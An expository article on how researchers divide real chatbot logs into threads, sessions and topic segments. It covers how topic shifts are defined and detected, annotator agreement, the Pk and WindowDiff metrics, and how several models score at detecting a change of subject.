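# Topic shifts and conversation boundaries in real chatbot logs

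## Messages, threads and sessions in chatbot logs

A chatbot log records what people typed to a chatbot and what it replied. Researchers study these logs to learn what people use chatbots for, how long they keep at it, and whether the replies get worse as a conversation goes on. Much of this work counts conversations. But people often use one chat for several unrelated tasks, or return to it hours later with something new, so a single conversation in a dataset may include questions about a cover letter, an oven temperature and a broken spreadsheet. A topic shift is the point where one of these tasks ends and the next begins. Many of the figures researchers draw from a log depend on how often topics shift and where they decide a conversation starts and ends.

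Three public collections matter most here. ShareGPT consists of ChatGPT conversations that users published through a browser extension, which creates permanent links to them, according to its Chrome Web Store listing. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat*, a collection of just over a million conversations, by offering free access to OpenAI's models to anyone who agreed to have their conversations collected. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a million conversations that visitors to their website had with 25 models between April and August 2023.

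### What the product sends to the model

The replies come from a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model keeps nothing between replies. OpenAI tells developers that each request to its models is "independent and stateless", so either the developer's own software or a service run by OpenAI has to supply the earlier messages each time. When a user sends a first message, the model receives one message. When the user sends a second, the model normally receives three: the first message, its own reply and the new message. At the user's nth message, it normally receives 2n − 1. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, likewise explains that every reply becomes part of the next input.

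The text a model receives can differ from the messages in the thread. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and Anthropic notes that chat interfaces may drop the oldest material first. Anthropic also tells Claude's users that the product sometimes replaces earlier messages with a summary when a conversation nears the limit. Products also add text the user never typed, such as standing instructions.

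OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT* tells users to select "New chat" to start fresh and says that the product remembers context within a chat. This button is the ordinary way to clear the history in ChatGPT. Changing the subject or returning after a few hours does not clear it. GitHub advises users of Copilot Chat, its programming assistant, to start a new conversation whenever they switch tasks, but leaves the decision to them. Some products do not offer this choice. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, studied Agnes AI, a Singapore-based chatbot that at the time gave each user one permanent chat and no way to open another.

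### The units

A *message* is one piece of text from the user or the chatbot. An *exchange* is one user message and the chatbot's reply. Occasionally a user sends two or three messages before the reply arrives. *S3-DST* (Das, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which divided logs of Microsoft's Bing Chat by topic, merged such messages into one, so each exchange still had one user message and one reply. A *thread* is the sequence of exchanges under one "new chat", which most datasets call a conversation.

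Papers use the word "turn" for both a message and an exchange. Zhao and colleagues define a turn as a user's request together with the reply, but then report that 10.46% of "user turns" and 6.58% of "chatbot turns" in WildChat are toxic, where a turn can only be a message. Das and colleagues number each request and reply pair as a turn, but also call its two parts a user turn and an agent turn. *A Survey of Document Grounded Dialogue Systems (DGDS)* (2020), which covers chatbots that discuss a given text, uses separate terms. In question answering, it calls one question or one answer a turn, and the pair an exchange. Because usage varies, a "ten-turn conversation" may contain ten user requests or five. Readers can sometimes work out which is meant from a simple case. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison of datasets, Alpaca, a collection of single instructions with single answers, averages exactly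 1.00 turns, so turns there must be exchanges.

A *session* is a stretch of activity by one person, bounded by idle time. It may cover several threads or only part of one. The idea comes from the study of web traffic, where a session usually ends after a fixed period without a click, though no period is universally accepted. Halfaker, Keyes and colleagues (2014), in *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time*, note earlier advice to use about 30 minutes but argue for about an hour, based on several kinds of online activity. *What's in a Session* (2010) found that the number and length of sessions changed steadily with the cut-off and did not level off at any value, and concluded that a simple timeout cannot give a robust definition.

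Chatbot researchers also disagree about how long a gap should end a session. Li and colleagues start a new session after 30 idle minutes. In their example, a user asks for a product image for a coffee brand, leaves for 40 minutes, and returns to the same thread with a personal problem. They count this as two sessions, but under a one-hour rule it would be one. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) uses a one-hour rule and never treats activity in two ChatGPT threads as one session. It reports that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, a percentage that depends on how these rules divide the logs into sessions.

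A *topic segment* is a run of consecutive exchanges within a thread that concern the same matter, and a topic shift is the point where one segment ends and another begins. Nakamura and Eguchi (2026), in *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?*, needed this unit because the engineers they observed used their threads for anything that came up. In one thread, an engineer asked how to configure a feature on one maker's router, then asked why a connection on another maker's device was down. The second question did not refer back to the first, so the thread held two segments. Other cases are less clear, and the number of segments counted depends on the rule a researcher adopts for them. A *task switch* is a change in what the user wants done, which can happen without a change of subject. For example, someone who asks for a summary of a lease and then for a letter ending it has switched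 tasks but is still talking about the lease.

The *switch rate* measures how readily people change topic inside a thread:

switch rate = topic shifts ÷ (exchanges − threads)

The denominator is the number of places where a shift could occur. The first exchange of a thread cannot be a shift because nothing comes before it in that thread, so a thread of t exchanges has t − 1 possible boundaries. Das and colleagues set up the problem the same way. Over a whole log, the number of possible boundaries is exchanges minus threads. The numerator is segments minus threads, since each thread has one more segment than it has shifts. The rate is 0 if the topic never changes within a thread and 1 if every exchange after the first in a thread changes the topic.

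Subtracting the number of threads from the number of exchanges matters because many threads are too short to contain a topic shift. Only about 41% of WildChat's conversations go beyond one exchange, so dividing shifts by all exchanges would understate how often users change topic when they have the chance.

### One day, twelve exchanges

These units can differ widely, as an invented log shows. Marta uses a chatbot on a single day and presses "new chat" twice, once in the morning and once at 10:20.

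| Exchange | Time | Thread | What Marta asks for | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | 1 | A draft of a cover letter | Cover letter |
| 2 | 09:05 | 1 | A shorter version | Cover letter |
| 3 | 09:11 | 1 | A less stiff opening | Cover letter |
| 4 | 09:14 | 1 | 350°F in Celsius | Oven |
| 5 | 09:20 | 1 | A formula for monthly totals | Spreadsheet |
| 6 | 09:24 | 1 | A fix for the error it gives | Spreadsheet |
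| 7 | 10:09 | 1 | A note to her landlord, in Spanish | Landlord |
| 8 | 10:13 | 1 | A politer version | Landlord |
| 9 | 10:20 | 2 | A plan for a weekend in Lisbon | Trip |
| 10 | 10:26 | 2 | Cheaper hotels | Trip |
| 11 | 19:30 | 2 | A closing paragraph for the cover letter, which she pastes in | Cover letter |
| 12 | 19:36 | 2 | A spelling check of the letter | Cover letter |

There are 24 messages, 12 exchanges, two threads and five tasks. The five tasks make six topic segments, because the cover letter appears in both threads and a segment cannot cross from one to the other. Four segments are in the first thread and two are in the second. Topic shifts occur at exchanges 4, 5, 7 and 11. Marta also changes the subject at exchange 9, but this does not count as a shift because she opens a new thread. The switch rate is 4 ÷ (12 − 2), or 40%.

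How a log divides into sessions depends on the rule used. With a 30-minute cut-off, Marta has three sessions: exchanges 1 to 6, 7 to 10, and 11 to 12. The middle session includes the end of the first thread and the start of the second. With a one-hour cut-off, her 45-minute break doesn't end a session, so she has two: 1 to 10 and 11 to 12. Shi and colleagues also use a one-hour cut-off, but they end a session whenever the thread changes, which gives three: 1 to 8, 9 to 10, and 11 to 12. Two researchers could therefore report the same number of sessions and the same average length while disagreeing about where most of the boundaries fall.

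| If a "conversation" is | Marta has | Average length in exchanges | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything she did that day | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| A thread | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| A session, one-hour cut-off | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| A session, 30-minute cut-off | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| A task | 5 | 2.4 | 5 |
| A topic segment | 6 | 2 | 3 |

All of these averages are correct. Threads are the right unit for measuring how much text the product has to carry forward, and tasks are the right unit for measuring how much back-and-forth it takes to get a job done. Tasks are the hardest unit to recover, because that requires recognising that a cover letter discussed in the evening is the same one discussed that morning. Counting in messages would double every figure in the last two columns.

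Conversations in real logs also get shorter when researchers divide them more finely. Nakamura and Eguchi observed 105 engineers, who produced 4,007 exchanges in 815 threads, an average of 4.9 per thread. A language model divided the threads into 1,267 topic segments, which averaged 3.2 exchanges each.

### Why the length of a conversation matters

Developers and researchers often make claims about how models behave late in long conversations. Anthropic, for example, warns that a model's accuracy and recall degrade as the text it is given grows. These claims depend on what "late" means, and different definitions give conflicting answers in Marta's log. Exchange 8 is the eighth in its thread but only the second about the landlord. If the product sends the full history, the model receives fifteen messages at that point, twelve of them about the cover letter, the oven or the spreadsheet. Exchange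 12 is only the fourth in its thread, but it is Marta's fifth request about the same letter. A study that sorts exchanges by their position in the thread would classify exchange 8 as late and exchange 12 as early. If the reply at exchange 8 is poor, the cause may be the amount of text or the presence of messages about other tasks, and the study can't tell which from position alone.

There is evidence that earlier material left in a thread can harm later replies. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models answer the later messages in real threads from WildChat and a second collection, with different amounts of the history in context. Keeping only the most recent exchange often gave replies as good as keeping everything, while deleting the whole history made them substantially worse. In one thread, a user asked for code using one method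 of plotting complex data and later asked for another method instead. With its earlier reply in context, the model carried over a setting from the first method and introduced a bug, but it wrote correct code when that reply was removed. Both requests concerned the same subject, but the example shows one way that material from an unrelated task could also cause errors. It does not show how often this happens.

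The same researchers used a language model to judge how far each later message depended on what came before, and found that 36.4% could stand alone. This figure doesn't measure how often people change the subject, because a person can ask a self-contained question about the same subject or refer to something said earlier while moving to a new one ("now do the same for my other job"). Still, a thread with many self-contained messages is a poor proxy for one long piece of joint work.

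Artificial tests, by contrast, tend to stay on one task. Huang and colleagues point out that two earlier studies of decline over long conversations revealed a single instruction to the model piece by piece, so the topic never shifted. When quality drops at the eighth exchange of such a test, the model has been gathering the details of one job for seven exchanges, whereas at Marta's eighth exchange the model has been working on the landlord's note for only one.

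## What counts as a topic shift

Researchers disagree about how different two exchanges must be to count as a topic shift. A question about a lease followed by one about tenants' rights in general is a shift under some definitions but not others. The measured rate of topic shifts therefore depends on the definition as well as on users' behavior.

### How much has to change

Das and colleagues use one of the strictest rules. Their annotators marked a boundary only when an exchange had no relation to anything earlier in the thread. OpenAI's GPT-4 did the same task with slightly different instructions. The human annotators looked for any "syntactic, semantic, or topical relation", while GPT-4 looked only for topical and subtopical ones. A request such as "Now do the same for the other one" may concern something new, but it makes no sense without the request before it. Under these instructions,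 the human annotators would not mark a boundary there, but GPT-4 might.

Nakamura and Eguchi set a lower bar for a topic shift. They told GPT-4.1 to start a new segment whenever a new topic appeared, and to keep exchanges together when the user referred back to earlier messages. The two questions about different makers' devices ended up in separate segments, although both concerned BGP, the protocol that networks use to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. The stricter rule would probably join them because they share a protocol. Even the looser rule allows long segments. The longest had 42 exchanges, in which a junior engineer set up a new network switch one command at a time. The commands dealt with different features, such as adding users, setting the clock and enabling remote login, but all belonged to the same setup.

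Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Def-DTS*, tried to define a topic shift precisely by having a model sort each message into one of five types. A message is not a shift if it comments on what came before, answers it, or develops the topic by moving to a subtopic that it includes. A message is a shift if it introduces a related but different topic or changes the topic completely. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *TIAGE*, devised the original list for people labelling written small talk between strangers. In one example, a remark about huskies after "Pets are cute!" develops the topic. In another, "I love to eat too" introduces a topic after a question about art.

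This contradicts the rule for Bing Chat, under which any relation to the earlier conversation prevents a boundary. GPT-4o classed 284 messages from the small talk as shifts, of which 257 introduced a related topic and 27 changed the topic completely. A researcher who counted only unrelated topics as shifts could therefore exclude about 90% of them. It is also hard to distinguish developing a topic from introducing a related one. GPT-4o and the human annotators disagreed on about 27% of the messages that GPT-4o placed in either category.

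Lee and colleagues changed their rule for other collections. For one made of unrelated dialogues joined end to end, they dropped the "introduce" type. For *SuperDialseg*, a collection of conversations about documents, they counted a shift when a question concerned a different document from the one before. This criterion is clear, but most chatbot threads have no such documents to check.

*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) avoids judging relatedness by dividing ChatGPT and Gemini histories by vocabulary. A longer message starts a new segment if it shares no uncommon words with the user's previous message. Short messages stay in the current segment because they contain too few words to show a change. The method never splits a history with ten or fewer user messages, so Marta's first thread, with eight exchanges on four tasks, would count as a single segment.

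### Subject matter and task

All of these rules ask mainly whether the subject has changed. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, instead describe changes in what the user wants done. In simplified notation, the user's intent at message t is

I(t) = (f, C, R)

where f is the function the user wants carried out, C is the set of details that the function needs, and R is the part of C that the user has revealed so far. (The original notation also includes the correct answer, which the researchers use for scoring.) Suppose the user wants a vegan restaurant in New York but has mentioned only the city. Then f is "find a restaurant", C contains the city and the diet, and R contains the city. Three things can happen next.

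| Change | Function f | Details | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal | Same | C stays the same and R grows | "I am vegan" |
| Revise | Same | A revealed detail gets a new value | Brooklyn instead of New York |
| Switch | New | Some details carry over | Book a table at the restaurant |

Booking a table after finding a restaurant is a task switch but not a topic shift. Reveals and revisions are neither task switches nor topic shifts, although a reader who saw only the new message might mistake "How about Brooklyn?" for a change of subject. The distinction matters in practice, since Tack and colleagues found that task switches generally reduced models' accuracy more than reveals or revisions did.

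The three types do not cover everything people do in a thread. A switch has to share details with the previous task, so Marta's move from her cover letter to the oven temperature fits none of them. The scheme can also label a topic shift as a revision when the function stays the same but the material changes. If a user asks for a Spanish translation of a work email and then of a cake recipe, the function is still "translate", and one revealed detail, the text, has a new value. This counts as a revision, like replacing New York with Brooklyn, but most people would say that the topic had shifted.

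Das and colleagues label subject and purpose separately, with 49 subjects and four purposes: information, analysis, new content, and open-ended discovery, which includes casual chat. But they attach both labels to whole segments, and a segment can have only one purpose. If a user asks for an analysis of a lease and then for a letter ending it, the two requests form one segment because they are related, so the labels don't record the change of task.

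### A conversation that drifts

The same researchers had GPT-4 apply their rule to 5,100 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. In one published example, the user asks for a small story about a gingerbread man and then for a description of Lisp, a programming language. The user then asks the model to describe itself and its last adventure, which it says was a trip to the Grand Canyon. When the user asks whether it has been to Switzerland, it claims to have visited Zurich. The user asks how Zurich differs from the Grand Canyon, which place in Zurich the model likes least, how careful to be there, and finally what precautions to take in a large city.

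GPT-4 marked two shifts in these ten exchanges, at Lisp and at "describe yourself", and kept the last eight exchanges together as small talk. That gives a switch rate of 2 ÷ 9, or 22%. Each of the seven exchanges after "describe yourself" follows naturally from something before it, so the rule produces no more shifts, even though the model's personality and safety in large cities have little to do with each other. Someone using the five types might also mark shifts where the conversation turns to Switzerland and to safety, which would raise the rate to 4 ÷ 9, or 44%. Because the segment has one pair of labels, the question about precautions counts as small talk, though on its own it would look like a request for travel advice.

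### Hard cases

The table below applies the four main rules to six difficult cases. The results are interpretations of the rules as written, and several cases remain unresolved.

| Case | Das and colleagues | Nakamura and Eguchi | Lee and colleagues | Tack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related new task: summarise a lease, then write a letter ending it | No shift | No shift if the user refers back | Depends on "develop" or "introduce" | Switch |
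| Return: cover letter, spreadsheet, cover letter again | Unclear at the return | Unclear at the return | Probably a shift | Outside the three types |
| Digression: one oven question in the middle of the letter | Shift at the oven question, unclear at the return | Shift at the oven question, unclear at the return | Probably two shifts | Outside the three types |
| New output language: "Now in Spanish" | No shift | No shift | Probably no shift | Depends on how f is written |
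| "Thanks!" | No shift | Probably no shift | No shift | No change |
| Two requests in one message: shorten the letter and convert a temperature | No shift | Unclear | Unclear | Several changes at once |

Returns to an earlier topic are difficult because the new exchange relates to the start of the thread but not to the exchange just before it. The Bing Chat annotators compared each exchange with everything earlier in the thread. Taken literally, this method puts no boundary where Marta goes back to her letter, so the letter stays in the same segment as the spreadsheet. But Das and colleagues also define a segment as a run of messages that are all topically related, which would require a boundary there. Lee and colleagues have the model summarise at most two messages before the current one and three after it, so a topic that the user dropped earlier would probably look new.

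*GRAVITY* (2026), a paper on long-term memory for conversations, allows gaps in a topic, so a subject that comes back gets its old label, even in a different session. This suits a system that needs to find everything Marta has said about her cover letter. A researcher who wants to count shifts still has to decide whether each return counts as a shift.

The count is especially sensitive to how digressions are treated. Suppose a thread has ten exchanges, all about a letter except the fifth, which is a question about an oven. Counting both the departure and the return gives two shifts across the nine gaps between exchanges, or 22%, while counting only the departure gives 11%. *Twists and Turns* (2026) has a model ignore brief detours that return to the same focus, which would make the rate 0%.

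A change of output language usually doesn't change the subject. Whether it changes the task depends on how the researcher defines the function f. "Now in Spanish" reveals or revises a detail if f is "write a note" and the language is one of its details, but it switches tasks if f becomes "translate the note". In one LMSYS example, a user asks whether the model can speak Chinese. The model answers in Chinese, and the user, who doesn't speak it, asks for English. GPT-4 started a segment at the first question and kept the request for English in the same segment. The language is itself the topic in that conversation, whereas Marta would only be asking for another version of her note.

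Thanking the chatbot is a comment on its reply, so it normally stays in the same segment. In *GRAVITY*, however, greetings and small talk have their own topic, so counting label changes could add two shifts whenever a user exchanges pleasantries in the middle of a task. Users may also thank the chatbot and make a new request in the same message. Xie and colleagues found that many messages that change the topic begin with a brief comment on the previous one, and their annotators still counted these as shifts. Under a literal reading of the Bing Chat rule, "Thanks, that's perfect. What's 350°F in Celsius?" might not count as a shift, because the thanks relates to what came before, though the annotators probably didn't intend this.

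Two real requests in one message are a bigger problem, because all of these rules place boundaries only between messages or exchanges, never inside one. Suppose Marta asks for a shorter letter and an oven temperature in the same message. That exchange is related to the earlier one about the letter, and if she then asks a second question about the oven, the new exchange is related to the first oven question. The strict rule places no boundary at either point, so the shift from the letter to the oven is not marked. Merging several messages that a user sends before the reply arrives can have the same effect. Tack and colleagues allow several changes in one message in their definitions, but they assume only one in their experiments.

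### How well people agree

Before labelling the full set of Bing Chat conversations, three annotators worked through ten of them, containing 68 exchanges. Das and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators reached 0.83 for boundaries, 0.74 for the user's purpose and 0.88 for the subject. Agreement on the subject was easier to reach because the annotators chose from five options for each exchange, one of which the researchers had already picked as correct or nearly so.

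The boundary kappa of 0.83 probably also overstates how well the annotators agreed on the exchanges that required a judgement. The rule makes the first exchange of every conversation a boundary, so ten of the 68 answers were automatic. Conversations in the full test set averaged 1.51 segments, which suggests about five real topic shifts among the other 58 exchanges. On that assumption, a kappa of 0.83 corresponds to six exchanges on which one annotator disagreed with the other two. Without the ten automatic boundaries, the same six disagreements give a kappa of about 0.56. With ten real shifts instead of five, it would be about 0.7. The true value could differ from both estimates.

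The check shows that three people using the same written rule mostly agreed on ordinary threads. It provides little evidence about whether they would agree on returns, digressions or double requests, which may not have come up at all among so few shifts. It also cannot show that the rule matches what users themselves would call a change of topic.

Agreement was lower when Xie and colleagues had two people label each of 7,861 messages of small talk. Their kappa, calculated by a related method for two annotators, was 0.479. In the test set, the second annotator marked only 61% of the shifts that the first had marked. This result isn't directly comparable with the Bing Chat result, because strangers making small talk drift between subjects in a way that people asking a chatbot for help may not. Xie's annotators also had to distinguish developing a topic from introducing a related one, which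 the Bing Chat annotators did not. Coen (2025), in *When F1 Fails*, cites an earlier study in which annotators agreed poorly overall but substantially better on the most prominent breaks. A rule that marks only complete breaks should therefore produce higher agreement, partly because it leaves out the difficult cases.

Agreement can also be high because annotators are checking proposed boundaries, which is easier than placing their own. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a model to divide programming conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat by theme. Two annotators then judged whether the model's divisions were right for 383 of the resulting pieces, with a kappa of 0.87. Two people might both accept a proposed boundary even if they would have placed it differently themselves.

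### Why the rule depends on the purpose

Coen argues that topic boundaries exist only relative to a chosen level of detail. If a plan for a trip includes a discussion of hotels, which includes a discussion of prices, a reader can reasonably find one, two or three topics. Coen encountered this problem while building a memory system that uses topic segments to decide which earlier messages a model receives. In early prototypes, more boundaries cut off material that later messages depended on and led to incomplete summaries, while fewer boundaries mixed topics together. He reports these as observations from development and did not test them separately.

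Other researchers have chosen different levels to suit their purposes. Zhang and colleagues keep subtasks with their main theme because they want to see how a programming job unfolds, including the bug fixes. In *Twists and Turns*, each new hypothesis, experiment or result starts a new unit even when the broad subject is the same, which makes it possible to retrieve one experiment without the rest. *TRACE* (2026) investigates why a chatbot's replies failed, so each new question can start a segment, since the reply to each may have failed for its own reason. However, a clarification on the same topic within 30 seconds stays with the question it clarifies.

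How much harm a mistake does also depends on the use. If a product deletes the history at every boundary, a false boundary between the lease summary and the letter removes the lease just when the model needs it, so a strict rule is safer. The same rule is a poor choice for someone counting what people use chatbots for, because it counts the letter as part of a conversation about a summary. Recording topic shifts and task switches separately would serve both purposes, as long as the researcher also states how returns and digressions count.

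## How topic shifts are detected and how often detectors err

People can label a few hundred threads by hand, but a log may hold a million, so researchers use a detector, a program that marks the topic shifts in each thread. Detectors miss some real shifts and mark shifts where the topic didn't change. Both errors distort the switch rate, and they don't usually cancel out.

### Comparing vocabulary

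The classic method assumes that a new topic brings new words. Hearst (1997), in *TextTiling*, designed it for long articles. The program cuts the text into strips of 20 words. At each gap between strips, it compares the ten strips before the gap with the ten after it, ignoring common words such as "the" and treating different forms of a word as the same. The similarity of the two blocks is

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

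where aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times word i appears before and after the gap. The result is 0 if the blocks share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.

The program then looks for valleys, where similarity drops and recovers. A valley's depth is the drop from the peak on its left plus the drop from the peak on its right, so a gap with a similarity of 0.2 between peaks of 0.6 and 0.5 has a depth of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The cut-off for marking a boundary varies with the text. In the looser version, the depth must exceed the text's average depth minus one standard deviation. The stricter version subtracts only half a standard deviation.

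This works poorly for short tasks. Hearst's program requires at least three strips, or 60 words, between boundaries. Marta's question about the oven and the chatbot's answer might total 30 words, so the program could not put a boundary both before and after them. It also has trouble with a follow-up such as "make it less formal", which continues the task without repeating any of its words.

Word overlap is still used because it is simple to run on a large log. Wang and colleagues used a version of it to split more than 1.1 million user messages into about 395,000 pieces.

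### Asking a language model

Das and colleagues used GPT-4 to detect topic shifts. Their method, S3-DST, first numbers the exchanges in a thread and tags each message to show who wrote it. GPT-4 then receives the whole thread, the boundary rule, and the lists of permitted labels. For each exchange in turn, it writes a summary of up to three sentences, marks whether the exchange relates to anything earlier, and labels the user's purpose and the subject.

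The summaries are meant to keep the model from mislabeling exchanges in long threads. By the time it labels the twentieth exchange, the original text is far back in its input, and writing a summary makes it return to that text first. Without the summaries, boundary accuracy on Bing Chat threads fell only from 89.9% to 88.6%. In threads of three exchanges or fewer, the version without summaries also labeled purpose and subject about as well as the full method, but in longer threads the share of exchanges with both labels right dropped by over ten percentage points.

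In the published prompt, the field for the boundary decision is called "preceding topical relation", but "YES" in that field means that there is no relation. Das and colleagues define both answers in the prompt, so GPT-4 had the definitions it needed, but anyone reusing the prompt could easily misread the output.

### Pk and WindowDiff

The obvious score for a detector is the percentage of possible boundaries it gets right, but this counts a boundary placed one exchange too late as two complete errors, a miss and a false alarm. Researchers more often report Pk, which penalizes near misses less. *A Critique and Improvement of an Evaluation Metric for Text Segmentation* (Pevzner and Hearst, 2002) describes the calculation. Researchers choose two points in the thread that are k exchanges apart, where k is half the average length of a true segment. They check whether the detector and the correct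 answer agree on whether the two points belong to the same segment, then move both points along by one exchange and repeat. Pk is the share of positions where the two disagree, so 0 is perfect and higher is worse.

Pevzner and Hearst found that Pk usually penalises a missed boundary more than a false one. It can also overlook a false boundary close to a real one, because it asks only whether the two points are in different segments and not how many boundaries lie between them. Their replacement, WindowDiff, counts the boundaries between the two points and records an error whenever the detector's count is wrong:

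WindowDiff = positions where the counts differ ÷ (N − k)

Here N is the number of exchanges. Suppose a thread has 12 exchanges, four on each of three tasks. The true shifts come after exchanges 4 and 8. With k set to 2, there are ten positions to check.

| What the detector does | Pk | WindowDiff |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the shift after exchange 8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Places the first shift one exchange late | 0.2 | 0.2 |
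| Adds a false shift after exchange 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Adds a false shift after exchange 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Marks no shifts at all | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The last row shows why the choice of score matters. A detector that never marks a shift does badly on both measures, yet it is right about nine of the 11 possible boundaries, an accuracy of 82%. Its accuracy would be even higher if shifts were rarer.

### Benchmarks made by joining dialogues

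To score a detector, researchers need threads with known boundaries. Some join unrelated dialogues and treat each join as a topic shift, which avoids arguments over where a topic ends. DialSeg711, a common benchmark, consists of 711 such chains, built from two collections of dialogues in which people carry out tasks such as booking a hotel. *Unsupervised Dialogue Topic Segmentation with Topic-aware Utterance Representation* (2023) calls DialSeg711 a "real-world dataset", although the joined conversations never took place.

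Joining dialogues makes the shifts between them unusually clear. *Multi-turn Dialogue Comprehension from a Topic-aware Perspective* (2023) describes an English test set built from the same two collections. Its makers excluded multi-topic dialogues from one collection and deleted lines such as "thanks" and "bye-bye" to make the topics more obvious. The test set has none of the digressions, returns to earlier topics and related new tasks that make real threads hard to divide.

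S3-DST reached a Pk of 0.009 on DialSeg711, close to perfect. Das and colleagues were not surprised, because the topics change so abruptly, and suggested that the benchmark may be too easy for language models. Lee and colleagues then ran a version of S3-DST with GPT-4o that labelled single messages instead of exchanges. Its Pk was 0.087 on DialSeg711 but 0.439 on TIAGE, the human-labelled collection of small talk, where random boundaries scored 0.526. The gap between the two datasets is partly due to the S3-DST prompt, which uses a stricter boundary rule than the TIAGE labels do.

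Although Lee and colleagues' detector, Def-DTS, used the definition that suited each collection, its results varied widely. Their published counts give the detector's sensitivity, the share of real shifts it finds, and its specificity, the share of other places it correctly leaves unmarked.

| Collection | Source of the boundaries | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialSeg711 | Joins between dialogues | 98.7% | 99.5% |
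| TIAGE | People's judgements of small talk | 66.7% | 93.4% |
| SuperDialseg | A question about a different document | 61.2% | 93.5% |

The same detector missed about 1% of shifts in one collection and a third or more in the others. Only some of the TIAGE errors are due to the model, since it agreed with the labels (a kappa of 0.485) about as much as the two human annotators agreed with each other.

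DialSeg711 is also a poor guide to which method is better. When Lee and colleagues removed the summaries and the five message types from their prompt, the Pk error on TIAGE rose from 0.232 to 0.295. On a sample of 100 DialSeg711 dialogues, the shorter prompt did slightly better than the full one.

### What 90% accuracy on Bing Chat means

The Bing Chat test is more relevant because it used real chatbot threads with boundaries marked by people. S3-DST's accuracy there was 0.899. This is probably the share of exchanges it got right, since the annotators labelled every exchange and the paper's combined score is a share of exchanges, but Das and colleagues do not say so explicitly.

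S3-DST was less accurate than a detector that never finds a topic shift would be. The test set had 334 threads and 2,308 exchanges, with an average of 1.51 segments per thread, or about 504 segments in total. Of these, 334 start at the first exchange of a thread, and the remaining 170 start with a topic shift. A detector that marked only the first exchange of each thread, as the rule requires, would get those 170 exchanges wrong. Its accuracy would be 92.6%, or 91.4% if first exchanges don't count towards the score, and both figures are higher than S3-DST's.

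This result is open to doubt because the same table may report topic shifts as segments. It gives DialSeg711 an average of 3.87 segments, but other papers report 4.9, and a conversation has one fewer shift than it has segments. If the 1.51 for Bing Chat is also a count of shifts, the threads contain about 504 shifts, and the detector that never finds one scores only about 78%. Das and colleagues also estimate in the paper that over 90% of conversations in a larger Bing Chat sample covered multiple topics. This supports the same reading, because at most 51% of threads could have more than one segment if the average were 1.51 segments. The samples differ, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter.

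S3-DST's accuracy of 0.899 means it made about 233 errors, but doesn't show how well it counts shifts. If there were 170 shifts and S3-DST found 85% of them, it missed about 25 and raised about 208 false alarms. It would then have reported about 350 shifts, twice the true number. If there were 504 shifts, the same accuracy could go with a nearly correct total. Das and colleagues cannot release the Bing Chat logs for others to check.

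They knew of no public benchmark that resembled these logs, and most newer detectors have been scored only on small talk, joined dialogues or questions about documents. Still, researchers already use language models to divide real threads, as Nakamura and Eguchi did with GPT-4.1.

### Ten models and a sudden change of subject

Sinha, Steck and colleagues at Netflix (2026) tested whether models can detect a topic shift as it happens in *Beyond Continuity*. They were interested in chatbots that carry old material into a new topic. To create shifts, they joined the openings of different conversations from two collections: TopiOCQA, which contains questions and answers based on Wikipedia, and MSC, which contains personal chat between people playing assigned characters. They labeled the first user message after each join a "pivot" and every other message a "refinement" of the current topic.

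At each user message after the first, the model had to reply, label the message as a pivot or a refinement, and list the relevant earlier messages, all without access to later ones. This is harder than dividing a finished log into topics. When Lee and colleagues hid later messages from their detector, its Pk error on TIAGE rose from 0.232 to 0.269.

Sinha and colleagues report two main scores. Pivot F1 combines the share of pivots the model found with the share of its pivot labels that were right, and a perfect score is 1. The over-carry rate is the percentage of pivots where the model listed any earlier message as relevant. The correct list at a pivot is always empty, so a lower rate is better.

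| Model | Pivot F1, Wikipedia questions | Over-carry | Pivot F1, personal chat | Over-carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.546 | 78.1% | 0.634 | 95.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.622 | 88.2% | 0.548 | 94.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.214 | 75.6% | 0.295 | 99.1% |
| Phi-4 | 0.367 | 0.2% | 0.486 | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.612 | 44.6% | 0.812 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0.695 | 0.2% | 0.618 | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.373 | 2.9% | 0.497 | 20.3% |
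| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.941 | 0.6% | 0.703 | 10.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.871 | 0.4% | 0.713 | 4.8% |
| o3 | 0.973 | 0.3% | 0.763 | 30.9% |

The last four are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Three of them did best on the Wikipedia questions but worse on personal chat, probably because a new speaker's hobbies sound much like the previous speaker's. GPT-4o mini had the highest F1 on personal chat but listed old messages as relevant at every pivot, so a model can evidently recognise a new topic without discarding the old one.

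In a second version, the researchers began each pivot with a phrase such as "switching gears" or "on a different note". Pivot F1 rose for every model, with the largest gain for Llama on personal chat, from 0.548 to 0.774. Over-carry usually fell, but Gemma's rose on the Wikipedia questions. Real users who announce a change of subject are therefore easier to track than those who don't.

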